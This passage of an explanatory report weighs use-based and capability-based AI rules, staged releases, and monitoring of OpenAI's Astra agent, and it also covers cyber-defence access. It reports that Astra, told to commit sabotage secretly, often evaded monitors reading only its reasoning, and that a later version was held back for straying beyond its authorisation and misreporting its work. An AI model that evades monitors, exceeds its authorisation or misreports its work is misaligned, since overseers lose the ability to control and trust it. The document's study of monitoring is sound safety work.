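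Rules for particular uses avoid that problem. The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and sets duties for them that don't depend on how powerful the model is. This makes sense because even a weak model can treat thousands of applicants unfairly. Focusing on a particular use also makes testing more informative. An employer can draw test cases from its real applications, so the upper limit on the failure rate inferred from a run without failures applies to the work the agent will do. The employer can also estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

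A list of uses can only cover those its writers thought of, and a rule about hiring software does nothing to stop a model from helping someone break into a bank. Rules for capabilities are therefore better at preventing people from overlooking a dangerous ability, although rules for uses are better at preventing them from trusting an agent too far. OpenAI combined the two for Astra. The model's capability triggered the protections, but many of the restrictions depend on who is asking and what they ask for.

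### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release starts with a few users and adds more as evidence comes in. Its main advantage is that the evidence comes from real work. It also limits the damage while the developer is still learning. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks will produce about ten failures, while a release covering a million tasks will produce about 10,000.

Early users may not be typical, though. Vetted security professionals are unlikely to attempt a robbery, so their good record is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can sign up. Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal rare problems. Astra's general release was to go from selected organisations to millions of subscribers within days, which is probably too short to find failures that take weeks to appear. The advanced cyber functions were to follow much more gradually.

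Monitoring can catch some failures that testing missed, which raises c (the share of errors caught) in the delegation formula. OpenAI's system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that looks unauthorised. But it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so some harm may occur before it reacts. OpenAI also accepts that the system will sometimes miss misbehaviour.

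OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told it to commit sabotage secretly, it often got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but hardly ever past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore make sure the monitor can see the agent's actions.

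A developer also has to repeat its tests on each new version. In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6 Astra's good results on similar questions had evidently not carried over well enough to its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

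The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use openly available models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has since widened access for selected defenders. It has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

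There is some evidence that this access is useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two EU cybersecurity bodies reviewed 27 software projects using OpenAI's models, among others. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That is a high success rate for a specialised job, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.
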